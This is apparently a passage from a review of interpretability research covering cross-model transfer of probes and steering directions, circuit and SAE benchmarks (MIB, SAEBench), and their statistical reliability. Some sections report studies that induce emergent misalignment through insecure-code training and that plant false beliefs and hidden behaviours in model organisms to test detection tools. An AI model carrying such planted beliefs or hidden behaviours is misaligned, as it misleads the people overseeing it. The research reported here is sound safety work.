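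OLMo 2 and 3 differ enough from Pythia in architecture to make agreement between the suites informative. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) points out that OLMo 2 and 3 normalise after each block instead of before it, and also normalise the vectors from which heads compute their attention. Some studies already use one suite to check the other. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B for its main experiments and two Pythia models to test whether the results are specific to OLMo 2 7B. He, Shen and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B to check their Pythia results, and found that its unembedding, like Pythia's, changes most in the first few percent of training.

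In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on 91 simple tasks in models from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, but at different times. This suggests that the order of events in Pythia's training may generalise better than their timing. However, the similarity disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy relative to each model's best score, and the results show what models can do, not which attention heads do it.

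The newer suites are weaker than Pythia in its strongest areas, early checkpoints and comparisons between model sizes. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes after 1 billion tokens, while Pythia has ten from before that point. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, spread over as much as a trillion tokens, which is too few to locate a change at 2 billion. Olmo 3 has only two sizes, and its developers trained them on different amounts of text in some stages.

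The largest gap is still in measuring chance variation between training runs. Stanford researchers released GPT-2 models in two sizes, each trained with five different seeds, but the larger size has only about 355 million parameters. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but did not release the checkpoints. Cost is the obstacle for bigger models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million, so nine more seeds would cost roughly $25 million.

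## Experiments across model families

Comparing models from different families means losing most of the control that a suite provides, but agreement between families is better evidence about language models in general. Researchers can repeat the same analysis in each model and compare the results, or they can take a result from one model, such as a direction in its residual stream, translate it into another model's activations, and see whether it still works. Repeating an analysis shows whether both models contain something that fits a description, while translating a result also tests whether the two things correspond.

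### Repeating the analysis in each model

Few neurons in one model have a close counterpart in another, even when the models differ only in random seed, the smallest change a researcher can make. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such GPT-2 models. They chose this favourable case to get a rough upper limit on how much similarity to expect after larger changes. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five models and, for each neuron in the first, looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most closely.

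With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good by luck. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model, and subtracted the best correlation from that search. If *ρ* is a correlation with a real neuron and *ρ̄* one with a mixture, the excess correlation of neuron *i* over the four other models *m* is:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

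If a neuron's best matches average 0.8, against 0.25 for the mixtures, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

The neurons that passed had close matches in all four of the other models, usually at a similar depth. Many were also easy to describe. Some respond to a particular letter or to medical text, and one lowers the probability of numbers that could be years between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

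About 99% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have no counterpart in a model that differs only in its random seed. Failing to find a neuron in another family is therefore even weaker evidence of a difference between the families than failing to find a latent, which makes latents a more promising unit for comparing families.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched latents between models by running the same text through both and pairing each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. In most comparisons, this left 10% to 30% of the pairs.

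In the second stage, Lan and colleagues used two measures to test whether the surviving latents have the same arrangement in both models. For example, if the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" point in similar directions in one model, they should do so in the other. SVCCA finds weighted combinations of the vectors' entries in one model that correlate, across latents, with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. Rotating or stretching the space does not affect this score. RSA computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances, so stretching lowers the score.

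Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. RSA gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. The two arrangements are therefore similar if a linear map may stretch one to fit the other, and much less similar if distances have to agree. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for particular concepts. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each case, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets:

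| Concept | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

Only the score for countries in the Gemma models could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). But all these scores describe latents that had already passed a test for responding to the same words, so they don't show that most latents have a partner, which would be surprising given how much two dictionaries for a single model can differ. In a comparison of Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of the pairs survived, and SVCCA fell to 0.3.

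The method also works only on models that share a tokenizer, because it compares activity token by token. Each of the four main comparisons uses models from a single developer, and the closest to a cross-family comparison is Gemma 1 against Gemma 2.

Simpler analyses have covered more models. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that reported a single direction governing refusal in each of 13 chat models. That result doesn't establish whether the 13 directions correspond. The high SVCCA scores suggest a way to find out, since they imply that a linear map might turn one model's directions into another's.

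### Fitting a map between two models

Since models of different widths don't share a space of directions, researchers must translate a direction before using it in another model. To do this, they run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used such maps to transfer interventions between models. They trained each map on data from the task, and their models had at most 3 billion parameters.

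Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a much larger test and varied the texts used to fit the map. They used 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can serve as source or target, which gives 110 ordered pairs. The whole study ran on two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, with the two largest models compressed to four bits per parameter.

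Two of the tools they applied across models read activations without changing them. One, the correctness direction, picks answers to multiple-choice questions. To build it, they took 50 questions with known answers and had the model read each question followed by each possible answer. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences over all 50. On a new question, the tool picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along this direction. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

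The sentiment probe is simpler: the average activation for 50 positive reviews minus the average for 50 negative ones, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages. Both tools use activations from the residual stream three-quarters of the way through the model, at the last token of the text. The map pairs whole texts instead of tokens, so unlike the method of Lan and colleagues, it works between models with different tokenizers.

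Suppose each row of *X* is the source model's activation for one text and the same row of *Y* is the target's, with the averages subtracted from both. Ridge regression chooses the map *W* that minimises:

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large entries in *W*, which keeps the map from fitting noise. The formula uses no labels for right answers or positive reviews, so the researchers could fit the map on unlabelled text. To transfer a tool to another model, they passed the source model's activations for the texts that define it through the map and rebuilt the tool from the mapped activations. When the tool is a difference of two averages, this is the same as multiplying the source model's direction by *W*, apart from a rescaling.

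They compared each carried tool with a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the target's own tool, and a random direction from the source model carried through the map. The last control is the most demanding because it would show whether the map turns any input into something useful.

### Measuring recovery

Targets differ in how much they gain from their own tool, so Armstrong and colleagues expressed each result as a share of that gain:

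$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

On the two question sets, *E*<sub>native</sub> is the accuracy of the direction built in the target, *E*<sub>carried</sub> is the accuracy of the carried direction, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy without either, when the target's answer is the one it assigns the highest probability. On ARC, Qwen2.5 72B gets 58% without a direction and 93% with its own. A carried direction that got 80% would have a recovery of (80 − 58) / (93 − 58), or 63%.

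These are the average recoveries for the two question sets, and the accuracy of the sentiment probe, for maps fitted on different texts:

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus task texts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 school maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
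| Control: random source direction, first map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The target model's own probe averages 89.5% accuracy on sentiment. "Task texts" are unlabelled texts of the kind the tool reads, such as 256 further reviews. When the map was fitted with task texts included, tools carried over from another model did nearly as well as the target's own, and the controls did no better than chance.

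The large negative recovery figures for ARC come from the formula. Choosing at random scores about 25%, well below what the models score without any direction. Gemma 2 2B scores 52% without a direction and 65% with its own, so random choice gives a recovery of (25 − 52) / (65 − 52), or −208%. On TruthfulQA, the models score so low without a direction that choosing at random lowers their scores only slightly.

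The choice of baseline also makes the 16% recovery look worse than it is. In Qwen2.5 72B, a 16% recovery would mean an accuracy of about 64%. Measured from 25% instead of 58%, the same direction would keep 57% of the native direction's advantage. A poorly fitted map therefore probably transfers a good deal of information about correctness, but not enough to improve much on what the target can already do. The 16% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −23% to 46%, compared with 66% to 101% for the map with task texts.

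When the map included task texts, recovery was about the same within and across model families, at 99% and 98% on TruthfulQA and 85% and 88% on ARC. With ordinary questions alone, ARC recovery was 45% within families and 11% across them. Someone who saw only those two figures could have concluded that the direction for correctness is partly specific to each family, although the intervals overlap widely. The tools also transferred between chat models and four base models, though less completely on ARC.

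### Why the map's texts matter

The figure for ARC is low even though the 5,400 ordinary questions include 600 from ARC. Those questions come without answers, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer and depends on how the activation changes when the answer is right. A map fitted only on questions has no examples of that change in the target.

Ridge regression makes this failure predictable. If the source model's activations never vary along some direction in the training texts, a weight for that direction can't reduce the prediction error, but it still adds to the penalty. The best weight is then zero, and the map erases the direction. When the training texts also include the possible answers to 200 questions from each dataset, the activations vary along the direction for correctness, even without labels for which answers are right. Ten questions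 from each dataset raised the average ARC recovery from 16% to 43%, 25 raised it to 65%, and 100 raised it to 83%. With ten questions, the average ranged from 14% to 65% over five draws, depending on which questions were chosen.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this reasoning into a coverage score, which is the fraction of a tool's length that survives the penalty. The source activations for the training texts have perpendicular axes of variation. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the sum of squared variation along axis *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is the tool's component along that axis, the score is:

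$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

For example, suppose a tool has equal components along two axes and λ is 1. If the training texts have a variation of 9 along the first axis and none along the second, the two fractions are 0.9 and 0, and the score is 0.64. If new texts add a variation of 4 along the second axis, the second fraction rises to 0.8 and the score to 0.85. On ARC, the measured average score rose from 0.58 with ordinary questions to 0.83 with task texts.

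They also proved what the score guarantees. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one satisfies:

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when the true relation between the models shrinks this direction much more than others. Even when κ is 1, a coverage of 0.58 allows an angle of up to 55 degrees, and a coverage of 0.83 allows up to 34 degrees. If κ is above 1.23, the bound on the sine of the angle at a coverage of 0.58 exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any angle. The proof explains why more relevant texts should help, but it doesn't predict a recovery of 88%.

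The coverage score followed recovery fairly well. Across all maps, pairs and seeds, their rank correlation was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Most of this correlation reflects differences between maps. When the researchers held the map's texts fixed and compared pairs of models, coverage hardly predicted which pairs did better on TruthfulQA or sentiment. Researchers can use coverage to judge whether the texts are suitable, but usually not whether the two models correspond.

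One also cannot compare scores between tools. With ordinary questions, coverage was 0.58 for ARC, 0.64 for TruthfulQA and 0.63 for sentiment, yet recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA. Recovery for sentiment was about 80% when measured from the 50% that guessing would get. Different baselines probably explain part of the variation in recovery, and κ may explain some of the rest.

Better evidence for the coverage account comes from predicting activations directly, without any tool. At three-quarters depth, a map fitted on one subject, such as law or programming, explained 39% of the variation in the target's activations on new texts about that subject. On the other eight subjects, it always did much worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did almost as well on each as the specialised maps, explaining 38% on average. Armstrong and two of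 these colleagues had earlier reported that maps fail between reasoning domains, and this result shows that they failed mostly because of the data they were fitted on.

Results on language show a similar pattern. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a learned map to carry steering vectors between models of different sizes. In one test, steering Gemma 2 2B with its own vectors succeeded 31% of the time for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, but vectors carried from the 9B model succeeded only 1% and 2% of the time. They found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. The map may have been trained on too little text in the rarer languages, though they didn't test this by adding more.

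### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found a much less encouraging result with both designs. Syed trained four small chat models on insecure code, which made them insert code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed the direction from the average final-layer activation before this training to the average after it, and subtracted that direction while the model answered 115 prompts. Repeating this analysis gave consistent results. The number of answers with unwanted code fell in all four models, and in three of them random directions of the same length changed that number by at most two. In Gemma, one random direction reduced it enough to leave the result in doubt.

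Syed then carried the directions between models with ridge regression. Six of the 12 ordered pairs showed a clear effect:

| Target | Fall with its own direction | Largest fall with a carried direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38 | 43 (from Gemma) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51 | 46 (from Qwen) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38 | 25 (from Qwen) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 0 |

In all six, however, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the effect. Syed concludes that the transferred directions disrupt the target generally rather than acting on a shared representation of misalignment.

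Armstrong and colleagues cite this among the mixed evidence that their coverage account is meant to explain. Syed's maps look poorly covered. They were fitted on 115 texts rather than thousands, apparently using activations from before the training on insecure code, so the texts may vary little along the direction of interest. The maps also connect final layers, where Armstrong and colleagues found a worse fit than at half depth.

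But coverage explains only part of what Syed saw. A badly covered direction should come out short or pointing the wrong way, and so have little effect, which doesn't explain why random directions had large effects. In Qwen, a random direction as long as the native one removed at most two cases of unwanted code, while one as long as the direction carried over from Gemma removed at least 22. Both tests used the same model, layer and prompts. The most likely difference is length, since Syed matched each control to the direction under test. If the carried directions were much longer than the native ones, any direction of that length might disturb the model enough to stop it writing code. That would also explain how Gemma's direction could have a larger effect in Qwen than Qwen's own.

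Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying native, carried and control directions at one fixed strength for each target. They steered with only a refusal direction, and the controls had at most 4% of the native direction's effect. The studies may therefore disagree as much because of the strength of the interventions as because of the texts used to fit the maps. They also measured different outcomes. A general disturbance can easily make a model stop doing something, such as adding code, but is less likely to make it start doing something specific. Separating these explanations would require shortening Syed's carried directions to the native length and then refitting the maps with activations from the models after training, which neither study did.

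Reading activations also worked better than steering in Syed's experiment. The carried direction distinguished activations before training from those after it with 72% to 93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs. Two of these 11 results provide little evidence because their intervals ran from 20% or less up to 97%.

Agarwal (2026) tested steering with a range of concepts. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it worked for most of them in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, but less well in smaller ones. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports results for all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Directions carried over from another model had the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage over the targets' own directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The recovery formula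 gives (71.0 − 65.7) / (68.0 − 65.7), or 230%, mostly because the targets' own directions barely beat the baseline by this measure.

The results of Armstrong and colleagues partly support Agarwal on small models. Steering worked well on their two smallest targets, with recoveries of 97% and 102%. But the same two models did poorly as sources for ARC, with recoveries as low as −25% for some targets, while every source above 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%. The small models' directions were of little use even in the models they came from. Llama 3.2 1B scored 34% on ARC with its own direction and 37% without it. A small model may therefore be a bad source simply because it has no useful direction to transfer.

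### What a carried direction shows about mechanisms

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an interpretability tool is an estimate of a mechanism that other models share, but their results support a narrower claim about what the models represent, not how they compute it. If a map perfectly predicts the target's activations on the texts that define a tool, the carried tool and the native tool are both the difference between the same two averages, so they are identical however each model works. A successful transfer shows that a map fitted on some texts also predicts the relevant part of the target's activations on others. This is a real finding, because transfer would fail between two models that store information in unrelated ways, and it would fail for a random direction carried through the same map.

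Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between models that share behaviour, an algorithm, represented information, or specialised components. Carrying a direction from one model to another mainly tests whether they represent the same information. For example, one model might classify a review by its strongest words, while another also tracks negation. On most reviews, both would end up with activations that separate positive from negative, and a linear map could connect the two. The models would differ on a review like "I can't say I was ever bored". If a carried probe still matched the second model's own probe on sentences chosen to separate the two methods, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than a match on another few hundred ordinary reviews.

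A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes with directions found by changing activations and observing the output. In a test on people's birth years in Llama 2 7B, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perpendicular, at 85 degrees, to the direction the model relied on. Adding a ridge penalty, chosen for its effect on interventions, reduced the angle to 26 degrees. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore tests transfer separately for reading and steering, and finds that the best direction for steering lies closer to a plain difference of averages than the best direction for reading does. Armstrong and colleagues built their tools from such differences, which is reassuring, but they never used the correctness direction or the sentiment probe to change a model's output. Nobody has yet shown that the target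 model uses the information these two tools read after transfer.

A failed transfer is even harder to interpret. If the only map had been the one fitted on ordinary questions, the 16% on ARC would have suggested that most models don't share a direction for correctness. Anyone reporting such a failure as evidence against universality should first show that the tool worked well in the source model and that the texts used to fit the map included the kind the tool is used on.

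How much work a carried tool saves depends on how much work it took to make. Armstrong and colleagues stress that carrying a direction requires no labels in the target model. When they tried to find the correctness direction using only the target's unlabelled ARC answers, recovery was −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction. But because the labels belong to the questions, a researcher who has 50 labelled questions for the source model can run the target on the same 50 and build its direction directly, with slightly better results on average. Carrying a direction therefore saves labelling only when someone has published the direction without the data used to build it.

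Reusing a tool across models saves more when the tool takes a lot of compute to build. Chen and colleagues initialized a larger model's sparse autoencoders with weights from a smaller model's, which could reduce the compute needed for training by 50%. *VERS* (2026) tests a compute-intensive tool that describes a model's activations in words and then rebuilds the activations from the description. A steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The tool itself transferred only partly, preserving 63% of the variation in the small model's activations but between 33% and 39% in two larger models. All these models share a family and a tokenizer, so this is an easier case than most. Armstrong and colleagues did not test latents or circuits, and they suggest that these may need a different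 kind of map.

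## Benchmarks that fix several models in advance

In the studies described so far, the researchers chose the models themselves. They often had good reasons, such as cost or the availability of dictionaries, but a reader can't tell whether the method would have failed on a model they left out. Benchmark designers fix the tasks, models and scoring rules before anyone submits a method. They can require every entry to cover every model, or accept partial entries and show the gaps in a public table.

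Without a list of models fixed in advance, testing can easily stop at one model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software package with 13 circuit-finding methods, each labeled by how widely the developers have tested it. They have tested six on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on GPT-2 with the name-completion task.

### MIB's tasks and models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with one track for comparing methods that find circuits and another for comparing methods that find where a model represents a particular quantity. The tasks are name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the ARC science questions. The second track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about cities.

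The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark concentrates on combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of answers right. The circuit track covers 12 of 24 possible combinations, if addition, subtraction, easy science questions and hard science questions count as separate tasks. Llama appears in all six tasks, Gemma in three, Qwen in two, and GPT-2 only in name completion. Name completion is therefore the only task that tests a method on all four models, and only Llama is tested on hard science questions.

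### How MIB scores a circuit

A circuit-finding method gives every edge in the model a score for importance. The highest-scoring edges form circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Everything outside the circuit then receives activations from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different right answer. If *m* is the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one, in logits, the faithfulness of circuit *C* is:

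$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *N* is the whole model and ∅ is an empty circuit. If the whole model scores 4, the empty circuit scores −4 and the circuit being tested scores 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2's copy-suppression heads. In this example, a circuit that scored 6 would have a faithfulness of 10/8, or 1.25.

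MIB summarises faithfulness over circuit sizes *k*, as fractions of the model, in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means that the method finds components that help the model succeed, while a low CMD means that its circuits behave like the full model. A circuit that outperforms the full model therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

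### Whether the rankings held

Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods included EAP-IG, the gradient method that Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia, and a method that learns which edges to keep. Selecting edges worked better than selecting whole components. Methods that estimated importance with counterfactual activations also beat those that used averages.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) organised a competition on MIB for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives scores on the benchmark's private test data that show how far these rankings carry over. For EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, counterfactual activations gave a better CMD than averages in all 11 columns of the results table, which combines addition and subtraction. The advantage varied a lot. On name completion, CMD fell from 0.29 to 0.03 in GPT-2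 but only from 0.18 to 0.15 in Qwen.

Some of this consistency may come from the scoring, since MIB also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits. The benchmark's fifth model is the only one with a known circuit, which its developers trained it to contain, so a method's edges can be compared with the correct ones. On that model, EAP scored slightly higher with average activations (0.78) than with counterfactual ones (0.73), where 1 is perfect. This result comes from a single artificial model, so it doesn't settle which choice is better.

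The advantage of edges over whole components depended on the task and the model. These are CPR scores for EAP-IG and the equivalent method for whole components:

| Task and model | Edges | Whole components |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| Name completion, Qwen | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| Name completion, Gemma | 3.20 | 1.52 |
| Name completion, Llama | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 1.16 | 0.77 |
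| Multiple choice, Gemma | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 1.05 | 1.87 |

Name completion has the same winner in four models from four developers, but on multiple choice the order reverses between Qwen and Llama. Testing only name completion would have missed this reversal. The higher CPR for whole components in Llama doesn't show that they describe the model better, because overshooting also raises CPR.

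### What the competition added

Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged several existing methods and got the best CPR scores, including 2.43 for name completion in GPT-2. Another team resampled the training examples and removed edges whose influence changed sign between samples. Its CMD score was the best or tied for best in four of the nine columns it entered. It scored 0.08 or below in eight columns but 0.45 in the ninth, multiple choice on Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

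The third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, shows most clearly why a fixed list of models helps. Its CMD of 0.02 on name completion in GPT-2 tied for best, so the method would have looked as good as any if the team had published only that result. On the same task in Qwen, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit.

The list didn't ensure complete testing, however, although it makes the gaps easy to see. The averaging methods have scores in only three of the 11 columns, all for GPT-2 or Qwen. Arad and colleagues suggest that teams may have lacked memory, time or access to processors before the deadline.

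### Locating a variable

In the second track, researchers propose that a model computes some intermediate quantity and use a method to look for it in the activations. For example, the quantity might be the carried one in addition, which is needed for 17 + 25 but not for 13 + 25. If the method has found the carry, moving that part of the activation from 17 + 25 into 13 + 25 should change the model's answer from 38 to 48. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

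The ranking of methods was much steadier here. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from examples of such swaps, scored higher than selecting individual entries of the activation in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was the carry in Gemma, where DAS scored 31 and selecting entries scored 33. Selecting sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents scored lower than selecting entries in all 12 available comparisons, six in Gemma and six in Llama (there are no SAE scores for Qwen). This agrees with Google DeepMind's negative results on harmful requests and extends them to a second model family.

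One team improved on DAS by adding non-linear steps. This raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 in Llama, but the team submitted nothing for Gemma. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method can learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't represent, so a higher score may come partly from the method rather than the model.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

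A circuit can score almost perfectly and still describe its model poorly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared circuits with their models separately on prompts the models got right and prompts they got wrong. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 when averages replaced everything outside it. It gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those that GPT-2 got wrong.

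The problem also appeared in MIB's newer models. A Gemma circuit for hard science questions, with 1% of edges, matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when the margin between answers is narrow, and any small disturbance can then change the answer. One Llama circuit matched 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones, but only 46.7% of right answers with equally narrow margins. On easy science questions in Gemma, however, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after correcting for margin. Because MIB focuses on tasks that models mostly get right, such failures are hard to see in an average.

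Later submissions also show how much the winner can depend on the score. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, score sets of components together so that backup heads can't hide the importance of the heads they replace. On MIB's public test data, one untuned run of their method beat circuits from MAttr, a rival method, on CMD. MAttr's GPT-2 circuits overshoot the model on name completion, which helps them on CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that both scores give circuits with 1% to 2% of the components as much weight as those with 50% to 51%, where nearly every method succeeds. They propose measures that favour small circuits, and their method does well on these too, but they designed the method and the measures together.

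### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, applied the same approach to dictionaries. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They also scored existing Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2B and 9B models. Their eight measures were:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the SAE's reconstruction |
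| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent has gaps that more specific latents fill |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change a city's country but not its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |
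| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes a bias, such as gender, from a probe for profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept |

In Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. Comparing the two by reconstruction alone would have favored TopK, which did worse on those five measures.

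Results from the two models agreed on reconstruction but not on the measures that use labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption). For example, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR in Gemma but not in Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues think that Pythia represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests, and they based their main comparisons on Gemma. Their explanation is plausible because an SAE can't isolate a concept that the model barely has. But the models also come from different families, so comparing only these two can't show that size is the reason.

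The measures themselves may be responsible for some of the disagreement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If the scores have standard deviation *s*, two single runs have to differ by at least this much before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

$$|\Delta|^*=2.776\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

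For TPP with 50 ablated latents, *s* was 0.021, so the threshold was 0.083. The average score was 0.094, leaving almost no room for a meaningful comparison. By contrast, sparse probing with five latents had a threshold of 0.012 and an average score of 0.852. Chanin found a similar pattern of noise on three other SAEs from different model families.

A more serious problem with SCR and TPP is that, with 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. On artificial data with known features, worse dictionaries scored higher on SCR when many latents were ablated. Chanin recommends using neither metric. The lack of a Matryoshka advantage in Pythia is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models, and the advantage in Gemma needs support from the other measures.

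Chanin's most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that SAEBench added after publication, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even this measure did not reliably distinguish similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, a different variant scored best for each seed on several common measures.

### Planted behaviours

MIB and SAEBench mostly use models whose inner workings nobody knows in advance. Researchers can instead build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, and test whether interpretability tools can find that behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results depend on how the model organism was made.

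The researchers planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models from OLMo 2 1B and the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods. Six of these used conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text. The seventh worked the behaviour into OLMo's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. The researchers also trained 96 more models, each to imitate the outputs of a model built from the other base model.

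A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so they adjusted training until the versions of each behaviour appeared at similar rates. They then applied four tools: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens (a variant that corrects for differences between layers), steering, and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

The training method strongly affected what the tools found, and its effect varied with the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that rankings of training methods "rarely transfer across families or architectures", where "families" are groups of models with the same planted behaviour, not model families such as Llama. Their comparison of the two base models, OLMo and Gemma, is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. For the Italian food preference, the two gave largely similar rankings with oracles and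 steering. The rankings differed substantially for the cake beliefs and partly for the submarines.

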